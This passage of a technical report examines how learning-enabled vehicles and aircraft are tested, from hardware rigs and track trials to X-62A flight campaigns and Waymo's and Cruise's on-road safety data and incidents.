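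The study describes another fault that a rig could have caught. An early version of the policy took as an input the time since the interception began, which never exceeded 45 seconds in the final training schedule. On the aircraft, the policy ran continuously while the operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the time grew far beyond anything in training and the policy behaved unpredictably. Running the flight software on a bench for several minutes before starting a simulated interception would have reproduced these conditions.

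A rig would not have found every problem. After the flights, the team found that an error in the simulator's physics had made turning about twice as hard as in reality. A rig with the same simulator would have repeated the error. In one flight against a real aircraft, the detection network locked onto something else in the sky, possibly a bird. The training simulation had no such false detections, so a rig based on it would have had none either.

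### What stays artificial

Most rigs send a computer-generated image directly to the car's computer, bypassing the lens and the camera chip. Wu and colleagues can instead point a real camera at a screen in front of a van. This setup tests the camera and its connection, but a screen can't reproduce the glare of a low sun or the depth of a real street.

Other sensors are even harder to imitate. *Using Digital Twins to Tame the Testing of AI/ML Systems* (Zurn and Arndt, 2023) discusses a military radio receiver that uses neural networks to identify radar signals. Its amplifiers and filters add noise and distortion that are difficult to model accurately, which is a strong reason to keep the real components in the rig. Jiang and colleagues point out that rigs often simplify wind gusts, GPS errors and worn motors, which can make the results too optimistic.

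The rig can also introduce its own faults. Jiang and colleagues noticed delays in the drone's control software when they connected it to their simulator, and they warn that such software may not keep up with control loops that run every millisecond. If testers don't measure the rig's delay, they may try to fix a problem that the real drone doesn't have.

Real hardware also runs only in real time, as Zurn and Arndt point out. One rig can run at most 2,880 thirty-second scenarios a day. That is far too few to measure a very low failure rate by counting failures, so developers usually have to use simulation to choose which scenarios to run on the rig. Zurn and Arndt propose combining a rig with a digital twin, a virtual copy of the system. Engineers would use the rig to check the twin, then use the twin for training and large numbers of tests. Zurn and Arndt describe a possible design and do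 not report results from a working one.

Finally, a rig tests one hardware configuration. A new chip, a different cooling fan or an updated driver can change the timing, and the next car off the production line may have a slightly slower memory chip. If a retrained network has the same structure, it needs about the same number of calculations per image, so the old timing results may still be a good guide. But its weights are different, so developers have to convert it again and check which pedestrians it no longer detects after conversion.

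## What do controlled trials of the full system add?

On a test track, the car's own camera feeds images of a real scene to the pedestrian network, and the brakes slow the car on real tarmac. The testers still decide when a dummy moves into the road, and a person in the car can take over if something goes wrong. Such trials can show whether a failure predicted in simulation happens in reality, and they can expose problems that no simulator or rig reproduced. They are also slow and expensive, so testers have to choose a few runs from thousands of possible ones.

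### Small faults that add up

A car can pass separate tests of its network, computer and brakes, then fail when all three perform slightly worse than expected. Suppose a car is travelling towards a pedestrian at 10 metres per second and would stop 3 metres short of her if everything worked as simulated. Low sun delays detection by 0.2 seconds, which adds 2 metres to the stopping distance. A hot processor adds another 0.1 seconds, or 1 metre. A damp road reduces the car's deceleration from 6 to 5 metres per second squared, which adds 1.7 metres. The car could cope with any one of these problems, but together they add 4.7 metres, so it hits her.

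A track run measures the combined effect even if nobody has thought of the individual causes. To find the causes afterwards, engineers need detailed records, such as when each image arrived and when the network first detected the dummy. Porter and colleagues recommend building data recording into autonomous systems so that testers can also collect such records from exercises and real missions.

### A hesitant pedestrian in California

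In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues used simulation to choose tests for a real car, then checked how often the simulation's predictions came true. The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. They tested it at GoMentum Station, a site near San Francisco with 19 miles of roads. They drove around one part of the site collecting hundreds of gigabytes of laser scans, camera images and location data to make a virtual copy of it.

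In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and then continues. Three numbers vary: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far she walks before hesitating, and how long she hesitates. She always walks in a straight line at 1 metre per second, because the researchers chose movements that the track's equipment could reproduce. They selected and ran the tests as follows:

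1. They wrote the scenario in Scenic, with every value in a range equally likely for each of the three numbers, and stated the safety requirement precisely.
2. A program called VerifAI drew 1,294 cases and ran them in simulation. It calculated a safety margin for each.
3. The researchers looked for groups of cases in which the car behaved similarly, and picked seven representative ones.
4. They ran these seven cases on the track with a pedestrian dummy, 23 times in total.

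| Result in simulation | Track runs | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 15 | 1 | 14 |

The car hit the dummy in one of the five runs where the simulator correctly predicted trouble. If the simulated results had no connection with the real ones, a split this favourable would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The simulator was therefore a useful guide to which tests to run, at least for this car at this junction.

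The exact percentages are much less certain. Five out of eight is 62.5 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be from 24 to 91 per cent. For the 14 safe runs out of 15, the range is 68 to 99.8 per cent. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the 23 runs as independent when many were repeats of the same case. The results also cover only one scenario, so they don't show how well the simulator would predict test results in others, such as meeting a cyclist at a roundabout.

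Even if 14 out of 15 cases that the simulator judges safe are also safe on the track, most real failures could still come from such cases. Suppose the simulator judges 950 of 1,000 cases safe and 50 unsafe. At the rates seen on the track, about 63 of the safe cases and 31 of the unsafe ones would go wrong in reality, so two-thirds of the real failures would come from cases that the simulator had passed. This calculation depends on a single bad run, and it would be too pessimistic if the safe cases chosen for the track were closer to failure than most. But it is a good reason to use track time on cases that look safe in simulation, as Fremont and colleagues did with most of their runs.

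The three cases that were unsafe in simulation but safe on the track don't necessarily mean that the simulator was wrong. The driving software could behave slightly differently each time, even when the researchers repeated the same simulation. On the track, they also triggered the dummy by hand. If a dummy moving at 1 metre per second starts half a second late, it is half a metre behind where it should be, which could change a narrowly unsafe result to a safe one.

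The researchers therefore also compared the simulated and real paths of the car and the pedestrian, and the smallest distance between the two. The paths had similar shapes but measurable differences. Such comparisons can reveal simulator errors that a pass or fail result would miss. For example, a car that stops 1 metre from the dummy instead of the predicted 4 passes the test, even though the simulator is badly wrong.

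### Choosing runs that can expose a bad simulator

A few well-chosen runs can also help to show what is wrong with a simulator. Suppose the real car needs more room to stop than the simulated one. It might be reacting 0.1 seconds later than the simulator assumes, or its brakes might achieve 5 metres per second squared instead of 6. Each fault would add a different distance:

| Speed (m/s) | Extra distance from the late reaction (m) | Extra distance from the weaker brakes (m) |
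|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 3.8 |

At 5 metres per second, the two faults have almost the same effect, and a hundred runs might not distinguish them. At 15 metres per second, their effects differ by more than 2 metres, so a few runs should be enough for the engineers to know whether to correct the simulated computer or the simulated brakes.

Testers also need some runs close to the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small error changes the outcome, and some far from it to catch large errors. They should write down the prediction before each run. If they adjust the simulator afterwards to match the result, the match shows only that the simulator can be made to fit, so they need a new run to check the adjusted version.

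### From simulated dogfights to a real fighter

The best-known controlled trials of learned agents took place on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that later flew the Guardrails tests. They were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the US military research agency DARPA began in 2019. ACE concentrated on the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), it did so because human pilots have to master basic dogfighting manoeuvres before moving on to more complicated missions.

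The programme made the trials more realistic in stages:

- In August 2020, agents from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16s. The winner then beat an experienced pilot in a flight simulator.
- In December 2022, agents from four organisations flew the X-62A against simulated opponents, with simulated weapons.
- In 2023, agents flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks in which the two aircraft approached nose to nose.

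DARPA had planned a stage with smaller aircraft between simulation and the X-62A. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the programme skipped this stage and saved a year or more. This was reasonable because a safety pilot in the two-seat X-62A could take control from the agent, and the aircraft also has an automatic safety trip system.

The company Shield AI, one of the four organisations, tested its agents in simulation and then on aircraft hardware before they flew. Its *Autonomy for the World* says the company expected an agent to win more than 90 per cent of matches in which it started on the attack, and to lose fewer than 10 per cent of those in which it started on the defensive. The company also measured how smoothly the agent used the controls. During a flight, the crew had to stop the fight if an aircraft descended below 10,000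 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another.

The team added rules about the F-16's structural limits shortly before live flights began, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). A simulated aircraft can survive a turn that would damage a real one, so training does not discourage an agent from making such turns unless its developers model the damage or forbid the turns.

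### What the flights found

Public accounts give few details of how the real flights differed from the simulations. DARPA reports "some differences" and no major problems in the December 2022 flights, but does not say what differed. ACE shared that month's 12 flights with another programme. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents to check how simulation and real flight differed.

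Shield AI reports that pilots noticed its agent closed in too aggressively when it was about to fire its gun, which made the fight hard to manage in the air. They suggested limiting the agent's closing speed based on its distance from the target. Engineers added this limit to the agent's training, and the company says that precision and safety improved immediately. If the agent had met the company's thresholds before flying, then meeting them did not rule out a weakness that was obvious to a pilot.

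The team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights, or almost 5,000 lines per flight, according to the Air Force account *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Breaking Defense (2024) reports that the team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day.

Sources disagree about what the 21 flights include. Defense One (2024) gives 21 as the total from December 2022 to September 2023, which agrees with Kohler, while Air & Space Forces Magazine and Overt Defense report 21 flights before the dogfights began. On either count, the number is small. If 21 independent flights of one unchanged agent had produced no dangerous failure, the rate of such failures could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight. The actual flights involved several agents and repeated changes, so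 they provide even less evidence about any single version.

Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, told reporters that its purpose was to show that people could test such agents safely in air combat. The flights are good evidence for this. The results of the dogfights are classified, so outsiders can't judge how well the agents fought.

### What a safety pilot can and cannot show

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports the same for the flights before them. This is encouraging, but it means only that the crew never thought it necessary to take over. A more cautious crew would stop a marginal manoeuvre that a bolder one might let continue, and would record an intervention.

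An intervention also prevents testers from seeing what would have happened next. If a safety driver brakes 20 metres from a dummy, nobody knows whether the car would have braked itself at 18 metres. Testers can recreate the situation in a simulator and let the software continue, but the answer then depends on the simulator they wanted to check.

People also need time to react. In the nose-to-nose passes, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, aircraft on a collision course would have covered those 2,000 feet in just over a second. A pilot who first noticed a problem at that distance would probably have reacted too late. Safety therefore also depended on limits that left the crew enough distance to react, and on the automatic trip system.

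The pilot's trust in the agent also matters, because a pilot who trusts it too much may take over too late. The ACE programme flew test pilots in L-29 training jets and used cockpit sensors to record their physical responses, which gave researchers clues about whether the pilots trusted the agent.

James Valpiani, the commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told The Debrief that the X-62A's safety features allowed the team to take "elevated technical risk". These features also explain how the team could fly new software within hours of changing it. As with runtime assurance, flight safety did not depend on the newest version of the agent being right, so the flights cannot show that an agent would be safe in an aircraft without those features.

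### Dodging a simulated missile

In autumn 2025, a project called Have Remy used the X-62A to test agents that evade missiles. Lockheed Martin built the agents with students from the Test Pilot School and announced the flights in February 2026.

The developers trained dozens of agents in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, a method called domain randomisation. For the car, this could mean training a driving agent with brakes that slow it at anywhere from 3 to 8 metres per second squared. The agent can't rely on one exact value, so it should still work if the real brakes fall somewhere in that range. The method doesn't protect against differences in conditions that nobody thought to vary.

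The best agents moved on to increasingly detailed simulators. Before the flights, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five agents were then tested on about six flights, according to participants interviewed by the magazine Aerospace America. In each test, the crew took off, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took back control once the agent had dodged the simulated missile, been hit or exceeded a safety limit.

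The agents mostly flew as expected, but some manoeuvres surprised the crew. To go left, a pilot would bank left and pull. One agent instead banked right and pushed the nose left, and the crew floated up from their seats. A simulator would record this only as a negative load on the aircraft. Whether the turn counts as a fault depends on what the agent is for, since it might be acceptable in an aircraft with nobody on board.

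The strongest claims about the project come from Lockheed Martin. Its *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that the flights covered more than 100 test points and demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", but gives no measurements of the difference between simulated and real flight. OJ Sanchez, a Lockheed Martin executive, is the source for the account in Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) of an agent evading a missile without the pilot's help. His briefing is also the source for the report in Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles* that the agents pulled just under 6 g and kept above minimum speeds without pilot intervention.

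The Air Force participants agreed that the training method carried over to real flight. This gives the company's claim some support, although the participants had worked on the project. The goal was not to evade every missile, because escape was impossible in some scenarios. The flights are therefore some evidence that simulation can predict what such an agent will do in the air, but almost no evidence of how likely it is to evade a real missile.

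Lockheed Martin also says that engineers recreated the agents' real behaviour in simulation, then fixed and tested updates within hours. The project included algorithms that monitor how closely an agent's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. Published results from these monitors would be much better evidence than the number of test points that the simulation-to-reality gap is small.

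### A real sensor and a real target

In May 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed what the X-62A's tests still lacked, including real sensors, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat. The HAVE HEAT campaign removed the first of these limits in April 2026, when the aircraft used live data from an onboard infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 jet. An Air Force spokesman says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* that the agent locked on to the target by itself, whereas human operators had done this in the earlier dogfights while the agent flew.

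| Trials | Opponent or threat | How the agent received its target |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | Simulated data |
| Dogfights from 2023 | Crewed F-16 | Human operators locked on |
| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missile | Simulated warning |
| HAVE HEAT, April 2026 | Crewed T-38 | The agent locked on, using an infrared sensor |

This was an important step, because a network that flies well with perfect information about its target may fail when sensor data is noisy or missing. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights, but not how many attempts failed or how hard the T-38 tried to escape. Even if the agent succeeded in 27 out of 27 independent attempts, its true failure rate could be just over 10 per cent.

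A second campaign that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, came closer to the combination missing from the Guardrails flights, in which a human pilot had tried to break the limits. It tested updated safety constraints on the X-62A with an autonomous agent from another supplier. The constraints should stop an agent from exceeding limits that its operators set. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) describes this purpose but gives no results, so it is unclear how often the constraints had to intervene or whether they held.

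### Increasing the risk in steps

Testers usually begin with trials in which a failure would do little harm. For the braking car, they might start by driving it at 10 km/h towards a stationary dummy on a dry track, then raise the speed, make the dummy move and wet the road. If they change one condition at a time, they can tell more easily what caused a failure. They also need to change several together before they finish, since some failures occur only under a combination of conditions.

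Each step should have a condition for moving to the next, and that condition should include agreement with the simulator. Suppose the car stops safely at 30 km/h but 2 metres beyond the predicted point. The testers then have no good reason to trust the simulator's prediction that the car will also stop safely at 50 km/h, so they should explain the discrepancy before they go faster.

Some systems are too dangerous to test in full and too hard to simulate credibly. For these, Porter and colleagues propose graded autonomy with limited capability fielding, modelled on the training of junior doctors. The developers train the system in all its skills, but at first certify only the least risky one, for use under supervision. While the system does this job, it records what it would have done if allowed to use its other skills. If the records and the supervised work are good enough, the testers allow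 a riskier skill or reduce the supervision.

Engineers could first let a car's software brake but not swerve. During ordinary trips with a driver, the software would record each time it would have swerved, and engineers would check whether the next lane was free. This could reveal many bad decisions without putting anyone at risk. But because the car never actually swerves, the records, like replay, can't show whether it would have regained control afterwards or how the driver behind would have reacted. Engineers therefore still need to test swerving on a track before they allow it on a road.

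The comparison with junior doctors also fails when developers retrain the network. Learning to swerve may make a network worse at braking, whereas doctors don't normally forget how to stitch a wound when they learn a new operation. Testers need to repeat at least some of the easier tests before giving a retrained car more freedom.

### What testers cannot stage

Time limits how low a failure rate track testing can establish. A team that manages 20 runs a day needs 150 days to complete the 3,000 failure-free runs that support a claimed failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent. Testers also often choose runs that are difficult or that will reveal an error in the simulator, so the failure rate on those runs is not an estimate of the rate on the road.

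Safety rules exclude some of the cases that matter most. In the GoMentum study, the car had to stay below 30 miles per hour in the test area, so the study could not show what it would do at 50. Testers can sometimes replace a dangerous limit with a harmless one. If they set an artificial floor at 10,000 feet, an agent that dives an aircraft too low breaks a rule without hitting the ground. This is a good test of whether the agent respects the limit, but the aircraft would handle differently in the denser air near the ground.

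Dummies also make collisions harmless, but a network may respond to them differently than to real people, for instance because their legs don't move like a walking person's. Testers can check this by comparing how well the network detects dummies and real people in matched images. A person's judgement is harder to replace. The dummy at GoMentum stopped because it was programmed to, whereas a real pedestrian may stop because she has noticed the car. If the car then slows down, she may start walking again, and the car must respond again.

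## What do operational trials and service data add?

On public roads, pedestrians react to a self-driving car, passengers leave its doors open, and other drivers cut in front of it. Operational trials and normal service can therefore reveal situations that testers never thought to stage, and the operator of a large fleet can measure how often its cars injure people. But a failure may hurt someone who never agreed to take part in a test.

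### Two kinds of test

In US defence practice, developmental testing checks whether a system meets its design requirements, while operational testing checks whether its users can do their work with it in realistic conditions. Suppose a braking system for delivery vans stops in time in 99 of 100 track runs, as its specification requires, but also brakes for the shadows of bridges twice a day. It passes the developmental test, but it fails the operational one if drivers switch it off within a week.

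The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), explains that the service has traditionally kept developmental and operational testing separate. An aircraft moves to operational testing only after it passes developmental testing, and goes back if it fails. The study concludes that this clear division does not work for AI, because a model in service will certainly meet conditions missing from its training data. Engineers need to detect when the model's behaviour changes, retrain it on the new data, and retest it in both old and new conditions. Military units may have to do some of this in the field, without a fast data link to the developers.

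The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook likewise treats testing as a continuum throughout a system's life. It warns that rapid changes to a system make it harder to generalise from any one test.

The department has meanwhile cut the office that oversees operational testing. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to get independent judgements of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He argued that some of its work was redundant, and the armed services have their own operational testers. But continuous testing produces more results to review, so the cut fits poorly with the guidebook's approach.

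### From shadow operation to full service

Developers can introduce a learning-enabled system in four steps:

1. In **shadow operation**, the software runs in a car that a person drives. It calculates what it would do but controls nothing, and the developers compare its decisions with the driver's.
2. In a **limited release**, the software drives a few cars in a small area, at first with a trained operator who can take over.
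3. In **staged expansion**, the company adds more cars, districts, hours or kinds of weather, and checks the results before each addition.
4. In **monitoring after release**, the company keeps looking for failures and changes in performance, and withdraws the system from conditions it can't handle.

Shadow operation produces far more data than people can review, so some developers record mainly the moments when the software and the driver disagree. A thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day produce 3.6 million seconds of driving daily. If the software disagrees with the driver in one second out of 10,000, reviewers have 360 moments to examine each day. The driver will have made the mistake in some of them. The recordings have the same limit as replay, because the software never controls the car.

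Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, has gone through these steps over many years. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in the cars. This was enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but detecting differences in serious collisions, which are rarer, takes more miles. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. By September 2026, it had more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

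Each step can reveal only harms common enough to occur during it. Human drivers have about 0.4 injury crashes per 100,000 miles on the streets where Waymo operates. A first release of 100,000 miles could show that a car blocks junctions every day, but it would provide almost no evidence about injuries.

Companies can also reverse an expansion. In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities because of problems around construction sites. According to the Arizona newspaper report *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, federal data showed no Waymo incidents connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the company had restricted its operational domain there without waiting for a crash.

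### 271 million driverless miles

Waymo's service offers the largest published body of evidence about a learning-enabled car. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

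| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |

The company also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86 per cent fewer that injure cyclists. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco.

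Waymo gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for these rates, and their approximate width can be worked out from the crash counts. The figures imply about 3 serious-injury crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark. If the benchmark is exact, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is roughly 85 to 99 per cent. For injuries of any severity, there were about 182 crashes compared with 1,023 expected, which gives an interval of 79 to 85 per cent. Chance therefore cannot plausibly explain the differences. But the intervals do not account for errors in the benchmark, and more miles would not correct those errors.

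### How Waymo built the human benchmark

Waymo's figures for human drivers come from police crash reports and official mileage data for the counties where it operates. The company counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also makes three other choices that affect the result.

First, it counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's records include its own cars' miles but not those of the cars they collide with, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the fair comparison.

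Second, it adjusts for crashes that people don't report. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the benchmark for injuries would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. The company does not adjust the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably favours the human drivers.

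Third, Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers in a city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 20 per cent of their miles downtown, their average is 2.8. If Waymo's cars drive 70 per cent of their miles downtown, the right benchmark is 4.8. Waymo calculates this with mileage data for small areas of each city. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

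### Checks and criticism from outside

Waymo researchers developed much of this method in peer-reviewed papers such as Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. The company chooses which outcomes to measure and supplies the mileage data. But the crash data come from reports that a federal order requires, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

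The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covering about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). For injury crashes the reduction was 81 per cent, very close to Waymo's own figure.

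The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

The IIHS result depends on judgements about which crashes people would report. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar rule and classed 26.8 per cent of crashes as definitely or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6 per cent for IIHS. If IIHS undercounted Waymo's driverless crashes in that proportion, the reduction would be about 61 per cent instead of 68 per cent.

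In the preprint, Jang also examines a more serious problem, which is that robotaxis are often empty. About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle, so there were fewer people to injure. In a sample of 167 driverless crashes, 28 per cent caused an injury, compared with 66 per cent of human-driven crashes. Among occupied driverless cars, the figure was 44 per cent. If Waymo's empty cars had caused injuries as often as its occupied ones, its overall injury rate might rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles, which would still be 72 per cent below the rate for human drivers. This estimate is rough, because Jang's sample is older and includes other companies. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82 per cent, which is a good reason to think that empty seats explain only a small part of the difference.

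Other critics object to comparing Waymo's cars with average drivers, some of whom are distracted or drive old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they argue that the figures mostly demonstrate the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of 25.3 million miles that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo addresses part of this objection. It found that bodily-injury claims were 92 per cent lower for Waymo than for all drivers and 90 per cent lower than for drivers of recent cars. Nobody has made a similar comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

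Waymo's cars improve on the benchmark much more for crashes at junctions than for rear-end crashes. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the 404 the benchmark predicts, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Jang finds that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hits them from behind. In most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, therefore, another driver probably ran into the robotaxi, although the robotaxi could still have contributed by braking unexpectedly.

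Companies write the descriptions in the federal reports, and this can affect research that relies on them. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes. Jang's language model classified it that way in only seven of those crashes when given the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the rear-end result.

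Jang could compare crash types across all the companies that file these reports, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most companies other than Waymo. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. NHTSA set up the system mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using data collected for one purpose to support a stronger claim than the data justify. IIHS's president, David Harkey, considers the present system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

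### Outcomes that are still too rare

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has not driven enough miles. At the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about three deaths in the 271 million miles its cars have covered. That is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if nobody dies. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Even if this were the only death in those miles, the data could not rule out a rate of 1.7 per 100 million at 95 per cent confidence. Waymo also points to simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it. This result is encouraging but depends on the simulator.

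Freeway crashes are also too few to compare, so the published reductions apply only to other roads. Some kinds of crash are rare even on those roads. For example, Waymo had 9 head-on collisions that set off an airbag, compared with the 13 expected from the benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

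Cruise told NHTSA in its recall report that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to move the car out of traffic after many kinds of collision, so it moved the car. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a similar collision. The company estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

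A limited release would probably not have revealed such a rare fault. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Cruise had reported about three-quarters of a million driverless miles to a California regulator. Even at the higher of the company's two rates, the chance of seeing the fault in that distance is about 7 per cent.

Simulation could in principle have found this failure, but only if someone had thought to test what the car does after a collision. A search for the smallest gap between car and pedestrian normally ends when they collide, because the car has then failed, but the worst part of this accident came afterwards. A track test with a dummy would tend to end at the same point. The instruction to pull over also looks sensible in isolation, because a stationary car in traffic is dangerous. A proof that the car always pulls over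 after a side impact would have been correct but would not have protected the woman underneath the car.

The correction also depended on what Cruise told the authorities, because a regulator that relies on companies' reports cannot monitor a fleet well when those reports are incomplete or false. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, stating that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for crash reports that left out the dragging, and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

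### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the United States must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, a media report showed a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, according to Asianet Newsable's *After NHTSA, US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Behavior*. Austin's school district then counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week, including one that happened while a student was still in the road.

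Waymo updated its software in November and filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars in December, but the problem continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the update was complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026.

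The inquiry is not a finding that the update failed, and the timing of the incidents alone cannot show whether it did. Suppose there were 30 incidents in the 13 weeks before the update and 40 in the 35 school weeks after it. Most incidents would have followed the update, but the weekly rate would have fallen by about half. To judge the update, NHTSA needs to know how many stopped buses the cars met in each period. Even so, a car that keeps passing stopped buses after a recall still has the fault that the recall was meant to remove.

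A stopped school bus is a familiar hazard that testers can easily stage, so the explanation for the Cruise collision does not fit here. The failure may have been too infrequent to show up in testing. A car that wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 staged encounters without a mistake. A fleet of such cars that meets 3,000 stopped buses a week would illegally pass about three of them.

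One incident also involved a remote assistant, a part of the system that most earlier tests leave out. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) bases this account on the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary findings. A simulation of the car alone would probably include only correct answers from the assistant. Operational testing should include the assistants, with their normal workload and the images they normally receive.

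None of the 19 violations appears in Waymo's crash comparison, because the cars hit nobody. A Waymo car did hit a child near a school in Santa Monica that January, and the child's minor injury meets the company's definition of an injury crash. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. Companies and regulators need to count dangerous behaviour as well as crashes, since a fleet can pass many buses before a child is in a car's path.

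### When service data go out of date

Waymo's 271 million miles come from many software versions. The company combines the miles because splitting them would make the results less certain. More than four-fifths were driven after the IIHS study period ended in 2024, so recent versions have the most influence on the combined figure. But combining the miles can hide a decline in safety from one version to the next.

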